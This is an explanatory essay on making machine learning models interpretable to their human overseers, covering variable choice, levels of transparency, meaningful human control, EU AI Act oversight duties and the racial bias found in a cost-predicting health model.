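# Explanatory variables and model transparency: making machine learning outputs interpretable to the people who oversee them

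## Explanatory variables, models and overseers

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to records of past cases and then applies to new ones. It takes in facts about a case and produces a number or a category, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the price an apartment will fetch. The facts that go in are the model's explanatory variables. Statisticians also call them predictors, covariates or independent variables, and machine learning researchers usually call them features. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use such models to make decisions about people. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) note that people increasingly use machines to help with decisions they used to make alone.

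An overseer is a person whose job is to monitor a model's outputs and who has the power to correct, reject or stop them. Overseers include officers who review individual applications and auditors who examine the whole model. Both need to see something of the model and understand what they see. A model is transparent if its variables, weights and structure are open to inspection. It is interpretable, for a given person, if that person can work out from this information why the model produced its output. A bank could publish every weight in a model and its own staff might still not understand the outputs. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) therefore argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable. Lipton (2016), however, found in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers often claimed their models were interpretable without defining the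 term, and that they meant several different things by it.

### From past cases to a score

Most models that score people are built with supervised learning. The developer collects past cases with recorded outcomes and picks a target, the quantity the model will predict. For a lender, the target might be whether a borrower repays. The recorded value for one past borrower (repaid or did not repay) is that case's label. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its predictions as close to the labels as it can. The developer then tests the trained model on cases not used in training, because a model that fits old cases well may still fail on new ones.

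This procedure does not supply reasons. In the later journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton describes a set of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A model trained on them may label every orange thing a basketball, and it will score well on any test pictures from the same set.

The simplest kind of model is linear. It multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results:

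f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the variables, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Take an invented bank that scores loan applications this way, with three variables:

points = 40 + 4 × (years in present job) − 1 × (debt payments as a percentage of income) − 10 × (missed payments in the last two years)

The bank approves applicants who score 20 points or more. Ana has been in her job for three years, spends 30% of her income on debt payments and has missed one payment.

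| | Weight | Ana | Ana's points | Average applicant | Average applicant's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | 40 | | 40 |
| Years in present job | +4 | 3 | +12 | 5 | +20 |
| Debt payments, % of income | −1 | 30 | −30 | 20 | −20 |
| Missed payments in two years | −10 | 1 | −10 | 0.5 | −5 |
| Total | | | 12 | | 35 |

Ana gets 12 points and the bank refuses her because approval takes 20. Training produced the 40 and the three weights, but someone at the bank chose the 20. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* stresses that a human, not training, chooses the threshold for models that sort cases into two classes. An overseer who thinks the refusal is wrong may therefore object to the data or to management's choice of threshold, and it helps to know which.

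*ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) gives several reasons why people find a model like this easy to follow. Each weight shows how strongly its variable moves the output. The contributions are added together, so no variable changes the effect of another. The same change in a variable also has the same effect everywhere. A missed payment takes 10 points off Ana's score, and it would do the same to any other applicant's. Someone who understands how the model behaves in one case therefore understands how it behaves in every case. This is not true of a decision tree, where the behaviour in one branch gives no clue to the behaviour in the next.

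### Three levels of transparency

Lipton separates three things people may mean when they call a model transparent. Simulatability concerns the model as a whole, decomposability concerns its parts, and algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that trained it. He uses "transparency" to mean some degree of understanding of the mechanism, which is broader than openness to inspection.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Ana's score takes three multiplications and a short sum. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. With 400 variables the loan model would still be linear, but no loan officer would work through it by hand. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, since a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may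 be harder to follow than a compact neural network. For a tree, size can mean the total number of branches or the number used in a single case. A tree may have thousands of branches while any one applicant passes through only ten, so a person could easily trace Ana's case and still have no picture of the whole tree. An advantage of simulatability is that researchers can measure it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to guess what a model would predict and recorded how far off they were.

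Decomposability asks more of the variables. Every input, every weight and every step of the calculation must make sense by itself. In the loan model they do: the 4 is what one more year in the job is worth, and everybody knows what a year in a job is. Now rename the variables, so that the officer's screen shows

points = 40 + 4x₁ − x₂ − 10x₃

and gives Ana's record as x₁ = 3, x₂ = 30, x₃ = 1. The weights are all still there and the total is still 12. The model is as simulatable as before. The officer can even report that x₂ took off the most points. But she can no longer tell whether 30 is a believable value for Ana or a typing error, whether it is sensible that the score should rise with x₁, or whether the law lets a bank use x₃ at all. Suppose that Ana in fact paid on time and the bank booked the payment late. With the names in place, the officer can ask for the bank statement, strike out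 the missed payment and arrive at 22 points, which is enough for the loan. With x₃ = 1 she has nothing to look up and no question to put to Ana.

Such models exist outside invented examples. *Credit Approval* (Quinlan, 1987), a well-known practice dataset, holds 690 credit card applications with 15 variables called A1 to A15. To protect confidentiality, the variable names and values are meaningless symbols. For example, A9 is either t or f, and the outcome, A16, is either + or −. A student can train a tiny decision tree on these data and follow it by hand from top to bottom, but still be unable to give an applicant a reason for the result.

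A variable can also have a clear meaning without helping anyone understand the model. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), compares two small decision trees that recognise images of digits. One uses hand-made variables such as the number of corners, and a reader can see why corners would separate a 4 from a 7. The other uses the brightness of 784 individual pixels. The pixel tree does much better for the same number of branching points, reaching 50% accuracy, but nobody can see why it splits on those pixels. Lipton argues in favour of neural networks that they work on raw inputs whose meaning is plain, while linear models often need heavily processed variables to match their accuracy. The pixel tree somewhat weakens this argument, because a reader can know what a pixel is without knowing how it helps to identify a 7.

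Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that models "are only as interpretable as their features". They had worked with social workers who screen reports of child abuse with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20, which a linear model calculated from over 400 variables. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the variables, more than from the model or the type of explanation. These variables already had names in ordinary language, so replacing x₃ with words is only a first step.

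Readable parts can also mislead, because a reader may take a weight with a familiar name for a fact about the world. Lipton warns that weights can change with the choice of the other variables. In his example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has variables for old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Räz accepts the problem but says it lies in using a model to understand the world, which is different from understanding the model itself. The distinction holds up in Ana's case. A year in the job does add 4 points in the loan model, but the formula doesn't show whether staying in a job makes people repay. An overseer needs to keep the two apart when she judges whether the refusal was fair.

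Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training methods work well for reasons researchers could not fully explain. The guarantee matters most to a bank that retrains its model automatically every month, and does little to help the officer reviewing Ana's file.

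Later authors have kept Lipton's three terms but changed their meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies algorithmic transparency to models whose path from input to output is fully open, a definition unrelated to training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. By that definition, the version with x₁ to x₃ would not count as simulatable, though anyone can compute its output by hand. Lipton's looser arrangement is more useful for oversight because it allows for a model that people can calculate but cannot judge.

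### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

With its names restored, the loan model is interpretable, because it is simple enough for its structure to serve as the explanation. Many models in use are not this simple. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a system that blocks suspicious payments using 250 decision trees and 87 variables. Each tree can be six levels deep and have up to 64 end points, for a total of up to 16,000. Inspecting such a model would not help anyone who had to decide about one payment.

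People instead use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of the output that a separate method produces after training. Some methods fit a small linear model that approximates the large one near a single case. Others present similar past cases, write a justification in words, or assign each variable a share of the output, as the attribution methods common in credit scoring do.

The argument for this route is that the developer can keep the most accurate model available and explain it afterwards. Lipton adds that humans are interpretable only in this sense. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but the process that produces those reasons may differ from the one that produced the diagnosis. He also thinks that demanding transparency can do harm if it wins doctors' trust but makes patients' care worse.

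The case against post-hoc explanations starts from the same comparison. People give reasons that are plausible and false, and Lipton cites admissions decisions in which praise for "leadership" or "originality" disguised discrimination. A post-hoc method can go wrong in the same way. In one line of work he discusses, researchers trained a second model to explain a game-playing program's strategy by imitating human players' comments. Its explanations may sound right without describing what the program did. A letter to Ana produced this way could emphasize her three years in the job when something else had caused the rejection. This objection matters more to an overseer than to most users, because a convincing explanation of a wrong decision removes her reason to investigate further.

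Post-hoc methods do not solve the problem of unreadable variables, because they usually explain an output using the same variables as the model. If the officer does not know what x₂ means, being told that it contributed most to the refusal is no more informative when a separate method reports it than when the officer reads it off the formula.

### Who wants to know what

Developers want a model that performs well and want to find out where it fails. They can usually accept variables that nobody else would understand. Zytek and colleagues observe that developers tend to choose variables for performance, often without asking whether an expert in the field could understand them.

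The person who decides case by case wants to know whether to follow the model this time. The payment system handles about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which about 0.08% are fraudulent. It detects 83% of the fraud, and 71% of the transactions it flags are fraudulent. That works out at roughly 3,900 flags a day, about 1,100 of them on legitimate payments. According to *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space*, the analysts who can lift a block need explanations in terms of variables that help them find those payments quickly. In lending, Tomsett and colleagues point out that the employee who meets the applicant often just passes on a result, under rules that more senior staff have set. Ana's loan officer is therefore not an overseer if she has no power to depart from the score.

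An auditor or regulator looks at many decisions, usually long after the bank made them, and wants to reconstruct each one exactly. The bank must therefore either store each decision with its explanation or be able to rerun the old model. If the bank has since retrained the model and a missed payment now subtracts 8 points, Ana scores 14, and an auditor who has only the current model cannot explain the 12 in her file. Tomsett and colleagues note that this requirement can become very costly when a model updates continuously.

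Ana wants to know what to change before she applies again or, if the bank relied on something false, what to dispute. She probably knows nothing about machine learning and not much about lending. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sets out that a bank that refuses an applicant on the basis of a score has to explain which characteristics of the credit record were responsible. The explanation should be traceable to items in the record, such as recent payment problems. Past borrowers whose records were used to train the model never see an output, but they may want to know what the bank did with their data.

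These wishes conflict in places. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how the formal documentation that auditors and regulators ask for can clash with the simplicity that end users want. The lender also worries that an applicant who understands the score too well will game it. Lipton gives the example of the debt ratio in American credit scores, which a person can improve by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same amount as before. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) uses a similar loan scenario and assumes that the bank explains itself truthfully, while granting that its interests may differ from the customer's.

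The people do not always fall neatly into groups either. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites both the technical standard IEEE P7001, which has five groups, including end users, safety certifiers and accident investigators, and an interview study which found that clearly distinct groups do not always exist. Tomsett and colleagues had this problem with a system that advises doctors on treatment. After some discussion about who makes the decision, they listed both the doctor, who would be held responsible for the treatment, and the patient, who has the final word on it.

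## Deciding how much the overseer must understand

Ana's loan officer, the manager who chose the 20-point threshold and an auditor who comes two years later all oversee the same model, but they do different things with it. Before choosing the variables, the developer has to find out what each of them must understand, because the variables limit what anyone can understand later. Many writers hold that people cannot control a system unless it is interpretable to them. If so, the bank owes every overseer an interpretable model, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Otherwise, good tests and a way to switch the model off may be enough for some overseers.

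### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

The claim took shape in the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack a target without human intervention. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. In 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where.

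In the phrase "meaningful human control", the word "meaningful" rules out control in name only. A soldier who presses a button every time a light comes on takes part in the attack without deciding anything. Diplomats have never agreed on what else the word implies. Liu and Xu report that the phrase has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and vague.

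By 2026 a group of government experts had been working on a common text for three years, and their draft included measures to improve users' "functional understanding" of a weapon. The coalition Stop Killer Robots, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), called this understanding a key component of meaningful human control. The July draft went further, prohibiting the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require, and requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep both provisions.

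The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, and their chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to the states a week later. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described a requirement of control and human judgement, and safety measures that depend on people being able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. He did not mention explainability. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia's delegate wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. The draft's "human judgement and control" had also become "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the original order but could accept the change, according to another United Nations transcript.

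The full conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states had called for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, but the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. The existing laws of war still apply to these weapons, but no new rule yet specifies how much their users must understand.

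The difference between explainability and understanding a system's effects also matters outside the military. In AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, the ICRC contrasts unpredictable autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path the shooter can foresee. The shooter needs to know where the bullet will go, but doesn't need to know the chemistry of gunpowder. It is less clear whether a loan officer can use a credit model without understanding how it works.

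### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control is Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Liu and Xu explain that it builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons for and against the action and is the person's own. The paper turns these ideas into two conditions for machines, called tracking and tracing.

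A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The bank subtracts points for missed payments because it believes that people who miss payments are less likely to repay. If the bank was late recording Ana's payment, this reason doesn't apply to her, but the model still takes off 10 points. In her case, the model fails to track the bank's reason for including the variable.

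The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others can rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects. At the bank this could be the manager who set the threshold, provided she knew how often the score is wrong. The condition would fail if the developer knew the model's weaknesses but didn't know that the bank would use it to refuse people, while the manager relied on the score without knowing its weaknesses.

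Neither condition requires the officer at the desk to know why Ana scored 12. A system could track the right reasons even if nobody were watching it. For tracing, only one person in the chain needs to understand the system's powers and effects.

Interpretability becomes important when someone has to find out whether a system produces its outputs for the right reasons. Lipton's image model tracks colour, although its makers want it to detect basketballs, and more tests of the same kind would never reveal this. Someone who could see what the model relies on might notice the problem at once.

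### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that control requires interpretability runs as follows.

1. A person controls a system only if she can change or stop what it does when there is good reason to.
2. She can do this only if she can tell when there is good reason to.
3. She can tell only if she can work out why the system produced its output.
4. She can work this out only if the system is interpretable to her.

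Therefore she controls the system only if it is interpretable to her. The last premise just repeats the definition of interpretability, but the others need examining.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two positions a person can have in a decision process. She is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without her, as when the bank's software holds every refusal until an officer signs it. She is a switch if the system decides by itself and she can step in, as when refusal letters go out at midnight unless an officer objects. Either position can give her control over the outcome, but she does not control it if she is a gate who signs everything.

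Having an overseer present is therefore a poor test of control. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), points out that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The same paper describes a tool that sorted suspects in Durham into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Police officers had the final say on each suspect and frequently followed the tool, which EDPS treats as a classic case of automation bias. But frequent agreement is weak evidence of this bias, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. One would have to know what they did when the tool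 was wrong.

Organisations also have reasons to exaggerate the role of their staff. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note that certain rights under EU data protection law cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company that can point to a human may not have to honour them. They advise readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports it.

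Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the capacity to intervene depends on both the causal influence to act and the understanding to recognise when action is needed. For example, an officer who can reverse any refusal but cannot tell which ones are wrong can only reverse them at random.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives a longer list of requirements. An effective overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, epistemic access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to carry out her decisions, and intentions that fit her role. The loan officer has causal power if the software lets her reverse a refusal and her manager accepts the reversal. She has epistemic access if she can see the score, the variables and Ana's bank statement. She may still lack self-control if she is exhausted or too anxious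 to act on her judgement. EDPS notes that operators sometimes leave an output alone because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. And if she gets a bonus for clearing files quickly, she may not intend to look for errors.

An interpretable model helps with epistemic access but not with the other three conditions. Even that access is incomplete, because the bank statement lies outside the model. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that interpretability is necessary. But a bank that buys explanation software and then gives its officers forty files an hour may still lack effective oversight.

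The disputed premise is that overseers must not only recognise that something is wrong but also know why the machine did it. Liu and Xu accept this without much argument. They call interpretability the basis of meaningful human control, because people can intervene effectively only when they understand how a system reaches its decisions. Gaube and colleagues say more cautiously that transparency and explainability "may be prerequisites" for effective oversight. The strong version has easy counterexamples. When a self-driving car drifts towards a barrier, the driver can take the wheel without knowing what caused the drift. But she can see the barrier herself, whereas Ana's officer cannot see whether Ana will repay.

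### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act does not cover weapons, but for other systems it contains a detailed list of what overseers must be able to do. The list is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These include models that score people's creditworthiness. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Depending on the risks and the context, the overseers must be able to:

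- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking account of the available interpretation tools;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

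The article gives overseers causal power and epistemic access, and its point about automation bias is loosely related to self-control, but it doesn't cover their intentions. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find that the Act also gives too little guidance on how an organisation should arrange oversight or how long it should last. They warn that explanations can themselves encourage people to rely on a system too much.

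The list does not explicitly require that an overseer be able to work out why a model produced a given output. The duty to let her "correctly interpret" the output comes closest. On a lenient reading, the officer interprets Ana's score of 12 correctly if she knows that approval requires 20 and how often people with such scores fail to repay. On a stricter reading, the reference to interpretation tools means she should also be able to find out that the missed payment lowered the score by 10 points. A developer would be wise to plan for the stricter reading. Wilson and colleagues observe that the legal meaning of effective oversight is not yet clear.

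The legislators chose a different safeguard for software that identifies people remotely, say from a camera image. Nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the law considers it disproportionate. The people confirming a match can compare the faces themselves without knowing how the software matched them.

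These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists individually, such as credit scoring and recruitment, so a new credit model like the bank's would have to comply from then. The 2028 date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts.

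### The case for reliability without explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, argues that we don't need to know why a medical AI system reaches its conclusions in order to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and that nobody is sure how lithium steadies a patient's mood. Doctors could use these drugs responsibly because experience and trials had shown what they do. London thinks we should treat medical AI the same way and demand careful evidence that a system is reliable for a defined use. An explanation would add less than people expect, since many treatments that made sense in theory did not work.

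Scott Robbins argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not the technology, so a harmless decision needs no explanation, however obscure the machine that made it. Liu and Xu similarly allow AI full autonomy over data entry and simple customer service but want people to make the final decision in surgery or the use of weapons.

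The catch in Robbins's title concerns the decisions that do need explaining. An explanation helps us only if we can check whether the model relied on acceptable considerations. But Robbins argues that if we already know which considerations are acceptable, we could write them down as rules and do without machine learning. This argument is weaker than it seems, because knowing which considerations are acceptable doesn't tell us how much weight to give each one. The bank may know that it should consider missed payments and still need data to find out whether to deduct 10 points or 4 for one.

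Another objection is that people are opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) ask in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* whether we hold machines to a double standard. The reason a loan officer gives may differ from what led to her decision, as Lipton said of doctors, but banks still let loan officers decide.

London's examples are enough to refute the claim that control always requires interpretability. Doctors, for example, have a good deal of control over what they do with aspirin. It is still unclear whether the overseer of a credit model is in the doctor's position, and there are three reasons to doubt it.

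### Where reliability is not enough

A test shows how a system performs under the test's conditions. EDPS warns against assuming that those conditions will last, and gives the example of a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky and the driver died. We also can't count on a system to notice that it has reached its limits and hand over to a person. An old aspirin trial is still informative because human bodies change slowly, but borrowers, wages and a bank's booking procedures can change within months.

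London could answer that the bank should simply keep measuring, as drug regulators do after they approve a medicine. It should, but this is difficult in lending because loans take years to go bad and the bank never finds out whether the people it refused, like Ana, would have repaid. An officer who can see that late bookings are lowering applicants' scores by 10 points may notice the problem in the first week. This is a good reason for somebody to look inside the model regularly, though not necessarily for every overseer to do so.

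Refusals also have to be justified to the people they affect. A patient who takes aspirin shares the doctor's aim, and if the drug fails she can try another. Ana is the one harmed if the bank's policy is right on average but wrong about her. Corrêa and colleagues describe accountability as a responsibility to justify one's decisions and answer for their effects. If the bank tells Ana that 90% of its refusals are correct, it hasn't explained why it refused her. She can't dispute that figure or use it to improve her chances next time. Corrêa and colleagues also discuss a teacher who learns that a failing student is ill or cares for siblings at home, and who can then respond to the cause. A model's variables may omit such facts, and the person affected can only bring them up if she knows what counted against her.

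The comparison with opaque humans is much weaker here. Ana needs a reason that the officer will stand by and that she can check against other decisions, not a description of the officer's brain. If the officer says that one missed payment is enough for a refusal, Ana can ask why her neighbour got a loan after missing two. A human who gives a false reason at least risks being caught this way. This is an argument about fairness, though, not control. A bank could control its model very well and still treat Ana unfairly by withholding the reasons. In many places, the law requires lenders to give reasons, whatever one thinks about control.

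To override a model well, an officer needs information that separates its wrong refusals from its right ones. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 applicants, and 900 of these refusals are right. If the officer knows only this, she has a one in ten chance of being right each time she reverses a refusal, so her best policy is to let every refusal stand. Now suppose she learns that 50 of the refusals involve a payment that the applicant disputes, and that 30 of those 50 are wrong. By reversing all 50, she corrects 30 errors and makes 20 new ones. The number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to 90, which is an improvement if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

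She can get such grounds without an explanation of the model. A radiologist, for example, can look at the scan herself. The EDPS recommends that systems show a confidence score as well as a clear rationale, and the officer could use low scores to decide which files to open first. Doctors who don't know how a drug works still know from its leaflet not to prescribe it to patients with stomach ulcers or certain allergies. This is probably the best point for London's view, since it shows that a person can have grounds for an exception without knowing the mechanism.

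But the doctor can use the leaflet only because she knows what an ulcer is and can find out whether her patient has one. An officer who saw only x₃ could not use such a warning. So even if the critics are right that the officer does not need the weights, she still needs variables that she recognises and can check.

### What each task requires

How much an overseer must understand depends on her task. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans. A senior radiologist audits individual diagnoses, so she has to understand the scans. A clinical safety officer monitors whether the system's performance drifts over time, so she needs figures from many patients. Neither could easily do the other's job, and the hospital has to give them different information.

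How much an overseer must understand also depends on when she can intervene. A driver cannot correct an emergency brake while it is braking. Baum and Laux point out that a person can exercise control beforehand by setting the brake's sensitivity. To set it well, she must know that a more sensitive brake will prevent some collisions but cause more unnecessary stops. Similarly, someone who reviews last week's log is too late to change the decisions in it, but she can adjust the system before it makes the next ones.

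Stopping a system takes the least knowledge of how it works, but it does take some. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could automatically push the plane's nose down. According to the EDPS, pilots had too little information and training, and they hesitated or struggled to override the software in emergencies. Two planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The pilots needed to recognise what the software was doing and know how to stop it, but they didn't need to know the formula that moved the stabiliser. Whoever stops a system must also know what will happen next, because a plane still has to fly and a bank's applicants still need an answer.

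The table applies this to four tasks, with examples from Ana's bank.

| Task | What the overseer must understand | Must she know why the model produced the output? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch an error in one case | What each variable means, how to check its value, and where the model tends to fail | Usually, unless she can judge the case independently or has clear warnings about when not to trust the model | The officer compares the missed payment with Ana's bank statement |
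| Justify or contest a decision | Which facts counted against the applicant, and how they led to the refusal | Yes, and the explanation must be true of the model | Ana proves that she paid on time, and the officer recalculates her score as 22 |
| Audit the whole model | Which variables the model uses, how refusals and errors differ between groups, and which version made each decision | For the model's general behaviour and for a sample of cases | The auditor finds other applicants who lost 10 points because of late bookings |
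| Stop the system | What normal operation looks like, which signs call for a halt, how to halt it, and what takes over | No | Refusals double within a week, and the manager sends all new applications to staff |

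## Choosing the target and the variables

A developer chooses the variables in Ana's file before an officer opens it. The developer first chooses the target, because a variable can only be useful for predicting a particular outcome.

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but its records don't directly show who they are. The developer has to choose a target that the bank did record, such as whether a borrower fell three months behind within two years. This target treats a woman who fell behind during an illness and later repaid everything as a failure, and a man who stopped paying in the third year as a success. Most targets are stand-ins of this kind. They become unfair when they match the real aim less closely for some people than for others.

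### When cost stood in for need

The best-known case is a commercial model used in American health care to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this model. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. Its makers had excluded race from the inputs. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

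The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and target, along with health records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But the score badly understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost ranks them below equally sick White patients. All of these patients had insurance, so the paper points to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work, childcare, distrust and discrimination.

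The study's headline figure, a rise in the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. To find out what a developer could achieve in practice, they also trained three new models that excluded race and differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

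| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The third model captures less of the spending, but that is a loss only if the hospital's aim is to find expensive patients.

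Human review hardly helped. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who got in, so the doctors may not be entirely responsible. A truthful explanation of the score might not have helped them either. A doctor who learns that low past spending lowered a patient's score could easily take it as a sign of good health, unless she also knows that the model's target is cost.

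Optum, the company behind the model, told the magazine Undark that the hospital had misused a tool meant for predicting costs. Obermeyer agreed that it predicted costs equally well for both groups but disputed that only one hospital used it this way. His paper supports him by citing an actuaries' review that also judged the ten most widely used models by how well they predicted cost. Optum repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. With a target that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

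Before releasing a model, a developer can check for such a gap by collecting the true outcome for a small sample and comparing it with the stand-in for each group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that its method needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to pick the least distorted of the same three targets. This is encouraging, although the right choice for that dataset was already known.

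### Questions for each variable

After choosing the target, the developer should ask some questions about each candidate variable before including it, because an overseer will have to work with every variable in the model. Some people recommend giving the model every variable the bank has, on the grounds that informative variables will improve the predictions and training will ignore useless ones.

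One consideration in choosing a variable is whether the bank will know its value when it decides on a loan. Suppose the old loan files record how many reminder letters each borrower received. This variable predicts default very well because the bank sends the letters after borrowers fall behind. The model will do very well in tests on old files, but the field will be empty for every new applicant. To prevent this, the developer has to reconstruct each past case as it stood on the day of the decision.

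Sometimes the most relevant fact cannot be collected reliably for everyone. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and colleagues, 2021) describes programmes that give cash to poor households in developing countries. A survey can measure income for a sample of families, but a benefits office cannot afford to survey every applicant, and applicants gain by under-reporting their income. The office therefore estimates income from education, family composition and possessions. Such systems have estimated error rates above 25% in Latin America and other regions, both for poor households they miss and for better-off ones they include.

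The developer should also ask who recorded the value, and whether it is a fact or an opinion. A missed payment is a fact that Ana's officer can check against a bank statement. A colleague's tick beside "seems unreliable" is an opinion that another colleague might not share, and the officer has nothing to check it against. In *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) recommend checking data against outside sources and flagging impossible values, such as a negative credit score. These checks catch typing errors but not prejudice. Even a correct fact can reflect the bias of the people who collected it. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give the example of criminal records, which can reflect biased policing, in an article reprinted in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood.

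There should be some reason to expect each variable to be relevant to the outcome. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These are not relevant to strokes but identify people who see doctors often, so the model may work less well for people who rarely do.

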